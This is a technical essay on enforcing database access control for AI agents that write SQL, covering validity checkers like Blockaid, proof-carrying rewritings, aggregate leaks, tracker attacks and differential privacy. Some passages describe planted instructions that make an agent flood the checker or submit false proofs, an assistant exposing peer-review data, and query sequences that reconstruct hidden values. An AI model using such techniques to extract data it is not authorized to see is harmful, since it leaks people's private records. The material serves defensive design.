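An exact check can still be practical for a guard even though the problem is NP-complete. Trying every way to map five atoms onto five others takes 3,125 attempts. With twenty atoms on each side, it takes about 10²⁶, but a sensible program abandons most combinations as soon as one atom fails to fit. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) makes the general point that programs now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems well, so NP-completeness has become a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up.

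A planted instruction could make the model write an atypical query, such as one with dozens of self-joins, to tie up the checker. A time limit solves this safely if the checker refuses any query it hasn't proved valid in time. The checker will then sometimes refuse a permitted query because it is complicated.

Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved that determinacy is undecidable, so no check for it can be sound, complete and certain to stop. Since a guard must be sound and must eventually answer, it has to refuse some permitted queries.

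A checker can still handle most queries by running two searches side by side. The first runs the chase, which will eventually confirm any query that the views determine on all databases, including infinite ones. The second looks for two finite databases that give the same view results but different answers to the query, and will eventually find such a pair if one exists. Both searches can run forever only if the views determine the query on finite databases but not on infinite ones. The administrator can add a special rule for any such query, but no finite list of rules will cover them all.

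### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a conjunctive rewriting may take a long search, but, as with other problems in NP, checking one is easy if it comes with a proof, in this case its two containment mappings. This suggests a division of labour that suits language models, in which the agent does the search and submits the mappings with its query. The checker could then unfold the rewriting, apply each mapping and confirm that every atom maps to an atom in the other query.

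Suppose the query has 10 atoms, the rewriting uses 10 view atoms, and each view definition has five atoms. The unfolded rewriting then has 50 atoms, and checking both mappings takes at most 1,000 comparisons. A brute-force search for one of the mappings could involve 50¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10¹⁷.

The model that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. Imagine that a planted instruction makes it send the earlier query P, for all the courses of Ana's classmates, and present V2(s, d) as the rewriting:

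P(s, d) ← Registered(Ana, c), Registered(s, c), Registered(s, d)

V2(s, d) ← Registered(Ana, d), Registered(s, d)

A mapping from P to the unfolded rewriting exists, because c can be mapped to d. No mapping exists in the other direction, because P has no atom Registered(Ana, d), so the checker rejects the proof, whatever explanation the model adds. The checker must require both mappings, because checking only the first would have let this query through.

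Lee and colleagues at Microsoft use this division of labour to make slow queries faster. A language model proposes rewrites of a query, and a separate procedure based on SQL Server's optimizer checks that they are equivalent to the original. In mathematics, Maier describes a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP and every claim must pass the proof checker Lean. Neither project applies the idea to access control. That application is an inference from the complexity results.

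Short proofs are not always available, because at the second level a proof may need a separate mapping for each of exponentially many cases. The agent can sometimes avoid this by citing a single earlier answer. For example, to get the AI class list, it could cite the recorded answer that Ana takes AI. The checker would confirm this answer in its own trace, add the atom Registered(Ana, AI) to the query and test the rewriting V2(s, AI) as usual.

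An agent that can produce a rewriting can run it directly on the views. This is safer because a faulty rewriting then gives a wrong answer instead of leaking data. Submitting a proof makes more sense when the original query runs much faster on the base tables, or when existing software generates the query and the model only has to show that it is permitted. Even if the agent runs the rewriting on the views, the two mappings can show that the rewriting answers the original question.

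## How does a working checker decide quickly enough?

A checker can safely refuse any query it can't prove is permitted in time, but it is only useful if it can approve most permitted queries before the user loses patience. Blockaid, which Zhang and colleagues built for web applications, uses general-purpose theorem provers to check queries. Because the provers are slow, Blockaid also turns each successful proof into a rule that it uses to approve later queries of the same kind.

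### One query from arrival to verdict

Blockaid is a database driver, the component through which a program sends SQL to its database. Every query therefore passes through it, and the database doesn't need to be changed. At the start of each request, the application sends Blockaid the user's identity.

Suppose Ana's agent connected through such a driver. It has already established that Ana takes AI, and now it sends the query for the class list:

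```sql
SELECT student
FROM Registered
WHERE course = 'AI'
```

Blockaid handles the query in these steps:

1. It parses the query and searches a cache for an earlier decision on a query of the same form. If an earlier proof covers the new query, it skips to step 4.
2. Otherwise it translates the query, the views, the database's own rules and the trace into a logical formula. The formula states that the query is forbidden.
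3. It gives the formula to several solvers at once and stops them all as soon as one finishes. If a solver proves that the formula can't be true, the query passes. If a solver finds that it can be true, or if none finishes within five seconds, Blockaid blocks the query and returns an error.
4. It sends the permitted query to the database unchanged, and adds the query and its answer to the trace.

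Blockaid accepts some easy queries without a solver. If a view shows certain columns for every row of a table, any query that uses only those columns must be permitted. None of Ana's views covers every row of a table, so this shortcut doesn't apply to her queries.

The programs in step 3 are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers and a related theorem prover, which try to determine whether a given formula can be true. Blockaid runs Z3, cvc5 and six configurations of Vampire in parallel because they have different strengths. With the cache switched off, Z3 usually finished first and Vampire never did. But when Blockaid needed a short proof it could reuse, Vampire was often the first to find one.

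### Two hypothetical databases

The formula describes a pair of databases that would show the query to be forbidden. The two agree with the views and the trace but give different answers to the query. Let R1(s, c) mean that student s takes course c in the first database, and R2(s, c) the same for the second. For the AI class list, the important conditions are:

- **Same view:** for every s and c, "R1(Ana, c) and R1(s, c)" is true exactly when "R2(Ana, c) and R2(s, c)" is true. This makes V2 the same in both databases.
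- **Same trace:** R1(Ana, AI) and R2(Ana, AI) are both true.
- **Different answers:** for some student s, one of R1(s, AI) and R2(s, AI) is true and the other is false.

Suppose s takes AI in the first database but not in the second. Ana takes AI in the first database, so V2 has the row (s, AI) there. V2 is the same in both databases, so it has this row in the second one too. Then s takes AI in the second database, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out the opposite case. No such pair of databases exists, so Blockaid allows the query.

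If the trace were empty, a solver could satisfy the formula with a first database in which Dee takes AI and a second that is empty. V2 would be empty for Ana in both, but the class lists would differ, so Blockaid would refuse the query.

Real SQL needs some adjustment to fit this logic. The logic deals with sets of rows, so Blockaid works with queries that cannot return duplicates, for instance because they contain `DISTINCT` or return a unique key. If a query has no exact translation, Blockaid checks a substitute that reveals at least as much, such as all the values behind a sum. If the substitute passes, the original is safe too, but Blockaid may refuse a harmless query because its substitute reveals too much.

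Blockaid also treats numbers and text as bare names that are either equal or different, because this made the solvers faster. For comparisons, it adds the rule that a < b and b < c imply a < c. The formula includes no arithmetic facts such as 70 + 80 = 150, so the solvers could not work out the university's overall average from V3.

### A stricter test that is easier to prove

Solvers proved permission faster when Zhang and colleagues replaced trace determinacy with a stricter condition, which they call strong compliance. Write A ⊆ B if B contains every row of A. A query Q is strongly compliant if Q(D1) ⊆ Q(D2) for every pair of databases D1 and D2 that obey the database's rules and meet two conditions:

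- V(D1) ⊆ V(D2) for every authorized view V.
- Oi ⊆ Qi(D1) for every earlier query Qi with answer Oi.

This is safe because the conditions apply in both directions. If two databases, D1 and D2, have the same view contents and fit the trace, they meet both conditions, so Q(D1) ⊆ Q(D2). They also meet the conditions with their roles swapped, so Q(D2) ⊆ Q(D1). The two answers are therefore equal, as trace determinacy requires.

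The trace only has to hold in D1, which makes the formula shorter. Every query in the trace already passed the same test, so any row it returned on D1 must also be in its answer on D2.

In exchange, Blockaid rejects some queries that trace determinacy would allow. These include queries whose answers can lose rows when a view gains rows, such as the query for five-flight routes over the views P3 and P4. When the trace is empty, strong compliance requires a rewriting in which adding rows to a view never removes rows from the answer.

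The other group depends on the absence of rows from an earlier answer. Suppose one of Ana's views lists the courses in which anybody has a grade. Her agent queries it and gets DB and AI, so nobody has a grade in OS. If the agent then asks for Ben's grade in OS, trace determinacy allows the query because the answer must be empty. Strong compliance treats the list of courses as possibly incomplete, so Blockaid refuses the query.

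Neither loss showed up in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where every query that met one definition also met the other. Ignoring missing rows also helps in long sessions, where contradictory answers in the trace would make every query pass. If Ana's agent finds in the morning that she doesn't take AI, and she joins the course at noon, the empty morning answer imposes no condition under strong compliance, so a later answer that shows her enrolled doesn't contradict it. Rows that contradict each other, such as two different grades for Ana in one course, could still make every query pass.

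### Turning one proof into many

A solver often takes hundreds of milliseconds per query, and a web page can depend on tens of queries, so the delays add up to seconds. Storing approved queries hardly helps, since the next user has a different name and opens a different page. Blockaid therefore generalizes each proof into a decision template, which pairs a form of query with the earlier answers that make it permissible.

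Say the trace of Ana's agent has two entries when it asks for the AI class list:

| Earlier query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ana's grade in DB | 90 |
| Ana's registration in AI | AI |

Blockaid first drops the entries it doesn't need to approve the query. When a solver proves a formula impossible, it can report which of the formula's conditions the proof used, a list called an unsat core. Blockaid discards the entries that aren't in this list, then removes the remaining ones one at a time, testing the query again after each removal. It drops Ana's grade because the query still passes without it, but keeps her registration because the query fails without it.

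Next, Blockaid replaces the constants with variables. The trace entry becomes "student x takes course y", the new query becomes "the class list of course z", and u stands for the user. Without further conditions, the resulting rule would be too permissive, because it would let Ana see the OS list once she knew that she took AI.

To find the right conditions, Blockaid lists all the simple equations that hold in the original case:

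u = Ana, x = Ana, y = AI, z = AI, u = x, y = z

Together these guarantee permission, but only for Ana and only for AI. Blockaid wants a weaker set that still guarantees it. It gets a starting point from another unsat core, which might contain u = x, y = AI and z = AI. It adds any equation on the list that follows from these, in this case y = z. Then it tries subsets, starting with the smallest. No single equation is enough, but u = x and y = z together are, so the finished template reads:

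> If the trace shows that user u takes course y, then u may run `SELECT student FROM Registered WHERE course = y`.

Once Ben's agent has established that he takes OS, its request for the class list matches the template with u = Ben and y = OS, so the checker doesn't have to run a solver. Users can share templates, because each template is a statement proved for all databases, but they must not share a trace.

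The smallest set of equations isn't always the weakest, but finding the weakest would take longer, and the smallest worked well enough. Many of the subsets tried during the search are too weak, and then the formula can be true, which solvers often fail to establish. Blockaid therefore searches only databases whose tables have a few rows, where Z3 finds counterexamples quickly. This can miss a counterexample that needs more rows, so Blockaid verifies the finished template again for tables of any size. If that fails, it raises the row limit and repeats the search.

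Some templates are narrower than necessary. In one test, the online-shop program Spree fetched pictures for the products in a customer's order. The policy allows this if a product is still on sale or belongs to the customer's order. Blockaid happened to use the first condition, so its template didn't cover discontinued products in an order. The template also applied only to orders with exactly three product variants, because an earlier query in the trace had listed three.

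Templates can also expose mistakes in a policy. Zhang and colleagues left out a join condition while writing the views for Autolab, a course-management program. They noticed the omission when Blockaid produced a template that let an instructor of one course see the assignments of every course.

Removing or narrowing a view in the policy can invalidate a template, and the administrator then has to clear the affected part of the cache. Adding a view can't invalidate a template. *Compliance in Databases* similarly says that storing view results and precompiling policy functions are worth the initial work if the policy is stable.

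### What the check cost on three web applications

Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on Spree, Autolab and a social network called diaspora. They wrote 84 views and changed 64 lines of program code for Spree, 57 views and 96 lines for Autolab, and 108 views and 19 lines for diaspora. Most of the code changes made the programs fetch less data, identify the user or send queries in a form that Blockaid could process efficiently.

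For each program, they timed five pages. These are the median loading times for some of them:

| Page | Without Blockaid | With cached decisions | Without the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora: a simple post | 169 ms | 174 ms | 2.5 s |
| Spree: shopping cart | 118 ms | 124 ms | 7.6 s |
| Spree: a previous order | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| Autolab: a quiz with submissions | 103 ms | 115 ms | 3.5 s |
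| Autolab: grades of 51 students | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

The "Without Blockaid" column shows the programs after the code changes. Across all 15 pages, Blockaid with cached decisions added 2 to 12 percent to the median page load time. Without the cache, pages took up to 236 times as long. The browser ran on the same machine as the server. Ordinary users also wait for the network, so they would notice the cached overhead even less.

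The cached figures are for a system that has seen every kind of query before. In a separate test, the researchers emptied the cache before each load and timed the individual web addresses that make up the pages. These took 7 to 422 times as long as without Blockaid. For most addresses, an empty cache was slower than no cache, because Blockaid had to build templates as well as prove permission. The Autolab grade page was an exception because it sends many queries of the same form, so templates from the first few helped with the rest.

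Blockaid allowed all the permitted queries in the benchmark. This is a good result for policies of that size, but the researchers had first rewritten the queries that used unsupported SQL. The benchmark also contained no forbidden queries, so it didn't measure how long Blockaid takes to refuse one. Even on the pages where a user tries to open a forbidden post, the application itself detects the problem using queries that the policy allows.

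### Checking without a solver

The optimizer-based check of Rizvi and colleagues needs no separate solver, because it uses a search for equivalent queries that the database performs anyway. Optimizers also tend to have rules for grouping and aggregates, which Blockaid's logic lacks. But this design requires changes to the database engine, whereas an organization can put a driver like Blockaid in front of a database it didn't write.

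*Fine-Grained Disclosure Control for App Ecosystems* (Bender, Kot and colleagues, 2013) describes a system designed with phone and Facebook apps in mind. The system gives each query a disclosure label, which is the set of views that can answer the query while revealing as little else as possible. For example, Alice's calendar might have one view with the times and names of her meetings and another with only the times. If an app asks when she meets Cathy, the query's label contains the fuller view, because the times alone can't answer the question. If Alice has permitted the app to see only the times, the system refuses the query.

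Bender and colleagues considered basing labels on determinacy but found it too hard to compute, so they used rewriting as a cautious substitute. Their labelling algorithms handle conjunctive queries and views over a single table, and they report that the algorithms scale well on realistic workloads. In the university example, the algorithms would cover V1 but not V2, which contains a join, or V3, which contains an aggregate.

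Zhang and colleagues object that this system and a successor from 2014 check only single queries. But the system can also add up the labels of an app's queries to enforce a limit across a session. For example, Alice can let an app see either her meetings or her contacts, but not both. Under such a policy, earlier queries make fewer later ones permissible, whereas in Blockaid earlier answers can only make more queries permissible. An organization might want the same kind of limit for an agent, for example to let it read either names or diagnoses during a task, but not both.

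*Information-Flow Control for Database-backed Applications*, by Guarnieri, Balliu and colleagues, describes a later system called DAISY that tracks data after they leave the database. DAISY labels each variable in a program with the rows that may have influenced it, and stops the program before it shows a user something forbidden. It slowed four test applications by only 5 to 10 percent. DAISY can let a program fetch a row and then decide not to show it, whereas Blockaid assumes that the user will see every row the program fetches. This advantage would probably disappear with a language model, because any row in the model's context could influence any word of its reply. A cautious tracker would therefore have to label the whole reply with everything the model had read.

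### What changes when an agent writes the queries

Speed may be less of a problem for agents than for web pages. A page has to load in a fraction of a second, while an agent's user is already waiting for a model to write each query. In a five-step task, half-second checks would add only two and a half seconds. An agent might not need the cache, although the slowest pages in Blockaid's benchmark suggest that some checks would take much longer.

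The cache would probably also work less well. A web application sends the same forms of query thousands of times, because a programmer wrote them once. A model can write the query for Ana's classmates with two copies of Registered one day and three the next. The two queries give the same answers (if both use `DISTINCT`), but a template for one doesn't match the other. A checker could reduce such differences by simplifying queries before it searches the cache, for example by using a containment mapping to show that the third copy is redundant. Requests that many users share, such as "show me my grades", might then match often, but an unusual analytical question would still need its own proof. The checker could build a template from that proof after returning the answer, so the user wouldn't wait for a template that may never be reused.

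#### Frequent refusals

Zhang and colleagues designed Blockaid for programs that rarely send forbidden queries, but an agent can produce them in ordinary use. For example, Evil Martians describe an assistant that added names, scores and written feedback to a list of peer-review assignments, even though nobody had attacked the system.

Blockaid doesn't cache refusals, so an agent that repeats a forbidden query triggers the whole search again. Each search can keep eight solver runs going for the full five seconds, because solvers are often bad at showing that a formula can be true. A timeout doesn't show whether the query is forbidden or just complicated.

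Blockaid uses a small-table search to build templates. A checker for agents could run the same search alongside the solvers and refuse a query as soon as it finds a counterexample, which might save time. The search would have to use trace determinacy, because a query that fails only strong compliance may still be permissible.

#### SQL that the checker cannot read

Blockaid does not support `GROUP BY`, `EXISTS`, `ANY`, general left joins or `IN` with a subquery. This hardly mattered in the three web applications, which each needed only one to five changed lines to avoid such features. But people use agents largely for analysis, where grouping is routine. If Ana asks in which course she beat the average by the widest margin, the natural query groups the grades by course. V3 would permit this query but also uses `GROUP BY`, so Blockaid could process neither the query nor the view.

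The administrator can tell the model in its prompt which parts of SQL to avoid. This is a better use of the prompt than stating access rules, because if the model doesn't follow the instruction, the checker rejects the query and the model has to try again, but no data leaks. Such an instruction doesn't help with questions that need grouping.

The prototype also leaves some safety checks to people. Suppose Ana has a view that shows who has a grade in which course but omits the grades, and her agent sends this query:

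```sql
SELECT student
FROM Grades
WHERE course = 'DB'
ORDER BY grade
```

The result contains only names that she may see, but in the order Ben, Cy, Ana, which reveals that Ben has the lowest grade. Blockaid's design prevents this by treating the sorting column as part of the output. The prototype skips that step, and it doesn't verify that queries return no duplicates either. Zhang and colleagues inspected the queries in their benchmark by hand instead. Nobody can inspect queries by hand when a model writes them while it runs, so a checker for agents would need to implement both steps.

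#### Longer traces

An agent may read thousands of rows in one session. Each row in the trace adds a condition to the formula and slows the solvers down. If an earlier answer has more than ten rows, Blockaid keeps only those in which a key value from the new query, such as a user number, first appears. Shortening the trace is always safe, and this method works well when a program fetches a list and then opens one item on it. If an agent fetches a list and then runs a broad join, its query may contain no key value, and the checker would drop rows it needs.

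A developer can look for wrongly refused queries by running a web application's test suite through Blockaid before release. An agent has no finite set of queries to test, so the absence of false refusals on 15 pages is weak evidence that Blockaid won't wrongly refuse an agent's queries.

#### Measurements on agents

No one seems to have published measurements of a checker that tests model-written SQL against authorized views, so its speed and rate of false refusals are unknown. Several systems from 2026 protect databases from agents by other means. *Postern* (FractalBox, 2026) rewrites an agent's query plan to fit a policy. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) keeps an agent from reaching other customers' data in a shared database.

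*Data Flow Control* (2026) enforces policies on agents' SQL inside the database and measures the overhead on TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries. The tested policies remove no rows, because its authors expect most queries to comply and expect policies that remove nothing to add the most overhead. A checker that refuses queries also needs to be tested with a realistic share of forbidden ones.

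How a checker handles queries it cannot prove safe matters as much as its speed. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a checker for model-written SQL that tests, among other things, whether a query joins tables in declared ways. The checker blocks a query if it can show a violation, but runs any query it cannot analyse. That may be reasonable for catching mistakes, but it would be unsafe for access control, because an agent could get a forbidden query through by making it too complicated to analyse.

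An organization could collect the missing figures itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a mode in which Blockaid logs suspected violations without blocking them, and can check a copy of the queries after they have run. If the agent works on invented data during this trial, no sensitive data can leak, and the organization could use the log to measure how often templates match, how long refusals take and how many permitted queries the checker fails to prove compliant.

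## What can an agent learn from permitted aggregates?

Blockaid can't process V3, the university's view of course averages, because the view uses `GROUP BY`. V3 is also the riskiest of Ana's three views. None of them shows Dee's grade in AI, but Ana's agent can work it out from permitted answers:

1. V2 shows that the AI course has two students, Ana and Dee.
2. V3 shows that the course has two grades with an average of 80. Only registered students have grades, so these are Ana's and Dee's, and they add up to 2 × 80 = 160.
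3. V1 shows that Ana got 100.
4. Dee therefore got 160 − 100 = 60.

The same steps reveal less about the databases course. Its three grades add up to 3 × 80 = 240, so subtracting Ana's 90 leaves 150 for Ben and Cy together. Ben could have 70 and Cy 80, or the other way round. If grades run from 0 to 100, Ana can also tell that neither got less than 50, because the other would then need more than 100. If she and Ben share their grades, they can subtract his 70 as well and find that Cy got 80.

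The checker worked correctly here. The views contain the answer to every query the agent sent, and Dee's grade of 60 can be calculated from them. The administrator revealed the grade by writing these three views, probably without noticing, since each looks harmless by itself.

Under trace determinacy, the checker refuses if the agent begins a session by asking for Dee's grade in AI, because the views don't determine that grade on every database. The agent then fetches the class list, the course's average and number of grades, and Ana's own grade. Dee has 60 on every database that fits these answers, so the checker now allows the same question. Refusing it again wouldn't protect Dee's grade, because the agent can already work it out by subtraction.

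*Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (2020) explains why views can leak a secret even when it is formally unanswerable from them. Unanswerable means only that the views hide the secret on at least one possible database, which may not be the real one. Ana's views would hide Dee's grade if the AI course had 200 students, but it has two, so they reveal it. An administrator who asked a checker whether the views determine Dee's grade on every database would be told "no" and could wrongly conclude that the grade is hidden.

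### Calculating one total from others

A checker that permits aggregates has to know which aggregates can be computed from others. Cohen, Nutt and Serebrenik, in *Algorithms for Rewriting Aggregate Queries Using Views*, give a method for working this out for counts, sums, minimums and maximums. They designed it to speed up queries by reusing stored results, but a checker can use it to find out which aggregates the views permit.

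Their main example is the pay of teaching assistants at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. One table records which assistant does which type of job in which course. Another records how much each sponsor pays for each type of job. The query asks for the total spent on each type of job, and there are two views to answer it from. In rule notation, with the aggregate after a semicolon:

Q(j; sum(a)) ← TA(n, c, j), Salaries(j, s, a)

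Positions(j; count) ← TA(n, c, j)

Pay(j; sum(a)) ← Salaries(j, s, a)

The rewriting multiplies the number of positions by the pay for one position:

R(j; k × p) ← Positions(j; k), Pay(j; p)

Suppose there are 12 lab instructors, and each gets $600 from the university and $400 from a science foundation. The join in the original query produces 24 rows, 12 with $600 and 12 with $400, which add up to $12,000. The rewritten query gets the same result by multiplying 12 by $1,000.

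This works because a count records how many rows the view merged. When a query joins tables, the numbers of matching rows multiply, so a count can be rewritten as a sum of products of other counts. A sum doesn't record how many rows were merged, since a total of 160 may come from two grades or from ten, and a grade of 0 doesn't change it. Cohen and colleagues therefore use only count views to rewrite a count, and at most one sum view, multiplied by counts, to rewrite a sum. Rewriting a maximum needs no counts, because duplicates don't affect it. The rewritten query can combine ordinary views with at most one view of maximums.

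The algorithm builds a rewriting piece by piece. It looks for a view whose atoms match some of the query's atoms one for one, replaces those atoms with the view, and repeats until views cover the whole query. The view must return every variable that the replaced atoms share with the rest of the query. For example, a view that counts each assistant's jobs in each course can't be used to count the assistant's sponsors, because it omits the job types that link assistants to sponsors. A view also can't be used to check a condition on values it omits. V3 returns only the number of grades in a course, so it can't be used to count the grades above 50.

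Any rewriting the algorithm returns is correct. If the query contains no comparisons, or uses no table more than once, the algorithm can also find every rewriting of the permitted form. In other cases it may miss one, and a checker that relied on it would then reject a permitted query. The restriction to one form matters because a count has infinitely many rewritings, such as multiplying it by itself and taking the square root.

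Averages are not on the list, but a checker can treat an average as a sum divided by a count, and so allow Ana's query for the university's overall average. Removing V3's count column would block that rewriting, but Ana could still work out Dee's grade. The AI course has two students and its average differs from Ana's grade, so Dee must also have a grade, and it must be 60 to produce that average.

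Zhang and colleagues chose a simpler treatment for Blockaid, which checks a sum as a request for all the values behind it. The request must include each row's key, because two students may have the same grade, and a set of bare grades would merge them. This query therefore counts as a request for every student's grade in every course:

```sql
SELECT SUM(grade)
FROM Grades
```

This is sound, and Ana can still get the sum of her own grades, since V1 shows those rows. But Blockaid would refuse the sum and average for the whole university, although V3 contains enough to work out both.

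In return, an administrator who can't include averages in the policy can't reveal Dee's grade through them. The administrator could get around the limit by storing the course averages in a separate table that everyone may read, but then Ana would get her averages and Dee's grade would leak again.

### Minimum group sizes and how to defeat them

An obvious fix is to hide averages over small groups. In his outline of the work by Rizvi and colleagues, Byun gives the example of a policy that lets users see a course's average only if more than ten students are enrolled. V3 would then omit both the AI course and the databases course. In a course with eleven grades, Ana would learn only the sum of the other ten grades.

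An average can reveal individual grades even when the group is large. If eleven students average 100 out of 100, they all got 100. Changes over time are a more common problem. Suppose a course has 20 grades with an average of 75 on Monday, and 21 grades with an average of 74 on Tuesday. If nothing else has changed, the new grade is 21 × 74 − 20 × 75 = 54. If Ana knows who took the exam late, she can tell whose grade it is.

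Size limits offer much less protection if users can choose the groups themselves. This is the situation in a statistical database, which answers questions about groups but never shows individual records. Stonebraker and Wong considered allowing averages over any group above a minimum size, and Byun's summary shows how three permitted queries would reveal one person's salary. The trick also works on the university's grades. Suppose students may ask for the average over any group with at least two grades, and Ana's agent selects students by alphabetical order:

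| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number of grades of students from Ben onwards | 3 |
| Average grade of students from Ben onwards | 70 |
| Average grade of students after Ben | 70 |

The first group's grades add up to 3 × 70 = 210. Without Ben's grade, the total is 2 × 70 = 140, so Ben has 70.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows that raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. In its example, a database covers 12 employees in a university's college of mathematical sciences and gives totals only for groups of two to ten people. Without the upper limit, a snooper could work out one person's value by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12.

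One employee, Dodd, is the only woman among the computer science professors. A snooper who knows this asks for two totals:

- The five women together earn $90,000.
- The four women who are not computer science professors together earn $75,000.

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The snooper has to tailor these queries to Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found a method that uses the same group against everyone. They call this group a general tracker. Let n be the number of people in the database and k the minimum group size. Any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. Here that means four to eight people, so the seven men qualify. To find the total q(C) for a group C that is too small to ask about, the snooper calculates:

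q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The first two terms count everyone in C twice and everyone else once. The last two subtract everyone once, which leaves only C. For Dodd, in thousands of dollars, this gives 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15.

A general tracker can exist even if each query must match at least a quarter of the records in the database. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find. They also conclude that severe limits on the number of records a query can match make a database useless for statistics and still don't secure its records.

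A validity checker helps against trackers because it doesn't let the agent choose its groups freely. V3 has one group for each course, and the checker refuses any average that can't be calculated from the views. This protection weakens as an administrator adds averages by year, degree programme and gender, because each new breakdown provides more totals to subtract from one another.

### Rebuilding a table from approximate answers

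A system could also make its answers slightly inaccurate, so that subtracting one total from another no longer gives an exact value. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how inaccurate the answers have to be. In their model, the database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether a student passed an exam. A query selects a set of people and counts how many of them passed, and the system's answer may be off by up to E.

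Suppose an attacker has asked about every possible set of students. The attacker then looks for any list of guesses, pass or fail for each student, that agrees with all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one agrees. Whichever list the attacker finds can't be far wrong:

- Take all the students who passed but whom the list marks as failed, and suppose there are m of them. The true count for this set is m, and the count according to the list is 0. Both are within E of the system's answer, so m is at most 2E.
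- The same argument applies to the students who failed but whom the list marks as passed, so there are at most 2E of them too.

The list is therefore wrong about at most 4E students. With 1,000 students and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 results right.

An attacker can't query every set of students, since 1,000 students form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that an attacker can rebuild nearly the whole table by querying randomly chosen sets, and that the number of queries needed grows only a little faster than n, the number of students. The calculation takes polynomial time and works if the errors in the answers are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 students. A system that answers this many queries about freely chosen groups must therefore make errors of roughly √n or reveal most of the secrets.

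### Stronger definitions of secrecy

Under determinacy, a secret counts as safe as long as the views leave some doubt about it. *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* (Miklau and Suciu, 2004) gives an example of views that meet this standard but still help someone guess the secret. Bob may see which employees work in which department, and Carol may see which phone numbers belong to which department. If they combine what they see, they still can't be certain of an employee's number, but in a department of four, each guess has a 25 percent chance of being right.

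Miklau and Suciu therefore require that the views don't change the odds at all. Let S be the secret query and V the views. S is secure if, for every possible answer s and all possible view contents v:

P[S(D) = s] = P[S(D) = s | V(D) = v]

The left side is the probability an outsider would give to the answer s before seeing the views, and the right side is the probability after seeing them. This standard, often called perfect privacy, follows Claude Shannon's definition of a perfectly secret cipher.

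The rule that a view must not change the probability of any secret answer is very strict. For example, a registration table might have only four possible rows, which pair the students Ana and Ben with the courses DB and AI. Each row is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so there are 16 equally likely tables. The view lists the students in the table, and the secret is the list of courses. DB is the only course in three of the 16 tables, so this answer has a probability of 3/16, or about 19 percent. If the view contains only Ben, three tables are possible, and DB is the only course in one of them, so the probability rises to about 33 percent. The view contains no courses, but it breaks the rule because it reveals something about how many rows the table has.

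Some pairs of views and secrets pass. The names of the employees in the administration department reveal nothing about the names in the shipping department, because the two queries depend on different rows. But Ana's views fail for Ben's grade, since they rule out anything below 50. Even V2 alone fails, because a student who is registered for a course is more likely to have a grade in it.

Miklau and Suciu studied views that hide rows or columns, and treated statistical databases as a separate problem. They assumed that each row is present or absent independently of the others, although they extended the method to some kinds of prior knowledge. Deciding whether conjunctive queries and views meet their standard is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is deciding conditional containment. The standard is of little use for aggregates, because an average worth publishing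 nearly always changes the probability of some fact about the people in it.

Differential privacy is a weaker standard that leaves room for statistics. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, describes its origin in a setting where privacy is difficult even if access control works perfectly, as it does in Dee's case. The idea is to add random noise to each answer so that no single person's data can affect it much. A randomized method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set O of possible outputs:

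Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make an output at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

For a count, the system can add Laplace noise, in which the probability density of an error x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). One person can change a count by at most 1, say from 12 to 13. This changes the distance between the true count and any given output by at most 1, so the density of that output changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. The average size of the error is 1/ε, or 10 if ε is 0.1.

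A sum of grades needs 100 times as much noise, because one student's grade can change it by up to 100 points. If ε is 1 and the number of grades is public, the average for a course with 500 grades is off by about 100/500 = 0.2 points, which hardly matters. For the AI course, which has two grades, the error is about 50 points, so Ana would learn almost nothing about the average. But if the average were accurate enough to be useful, she could work out Dee's grade from it.

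### A hundred noisy counts

An agent can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Suppose it asks how many students failed a large course, and the system adds fresh noise to each answer at an ε of 0.1. The standard deviation of one answer is √2/0.1, or about 14. Averaging 100 answers reduces it by a factor of √100 = 10, to about 1.4, so the agent can usually determine the count to within one or two.

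The definition accounts for this because the values of ε add up. A hundred answers at 0.1 have a combined ε of 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so hardly any guarantee is left. A system therefore sets a limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget, and stops answering when the queries have used it up. With a budget of 1, each of the 100 answers could have an ε of only 0.01, and their average would have a standard deviation of 14. A single answer that used the whole budget would have a standard deviation of 1.4, so repeating the question under a fixed budget makes the result less accurate.

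The system could save some of the budget by storing its first noisy answer and returning it when the agent repeats the query. But it would have to recognize the same query when it is worded differently, which is the equivalence problem that validity checkers face. The agent can also split the question, for instance by asking for men and women separately and adding the results, so it is safer to deduct from the budget for every new answer.

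A neater solution is for the administrator to add noise to the view V3 once, store the result, and authorize users to read only this noisy version. Under differential privacy, any calculation from published numbers uses no additional ε, so the agent can query the stored table any number of times. A checker can test those queries as it would for any other view, without tracking a budget. Only a refresh after new exam results uses more ε. However, the agent must be given the size of the noise, or it may tell Ana that a course has become harder when only the noise has changed.

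### Training a model to notice

A model could instead learn to recognize a harmful series of queries. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to do this. The model receives the table definitions, a secrecy rule in English, the earlier questions and queries, and a new question. It reasons about whether the answer would break the rule, then writes the SQL. The system withholds the SQL if the model judged the request unsafe.

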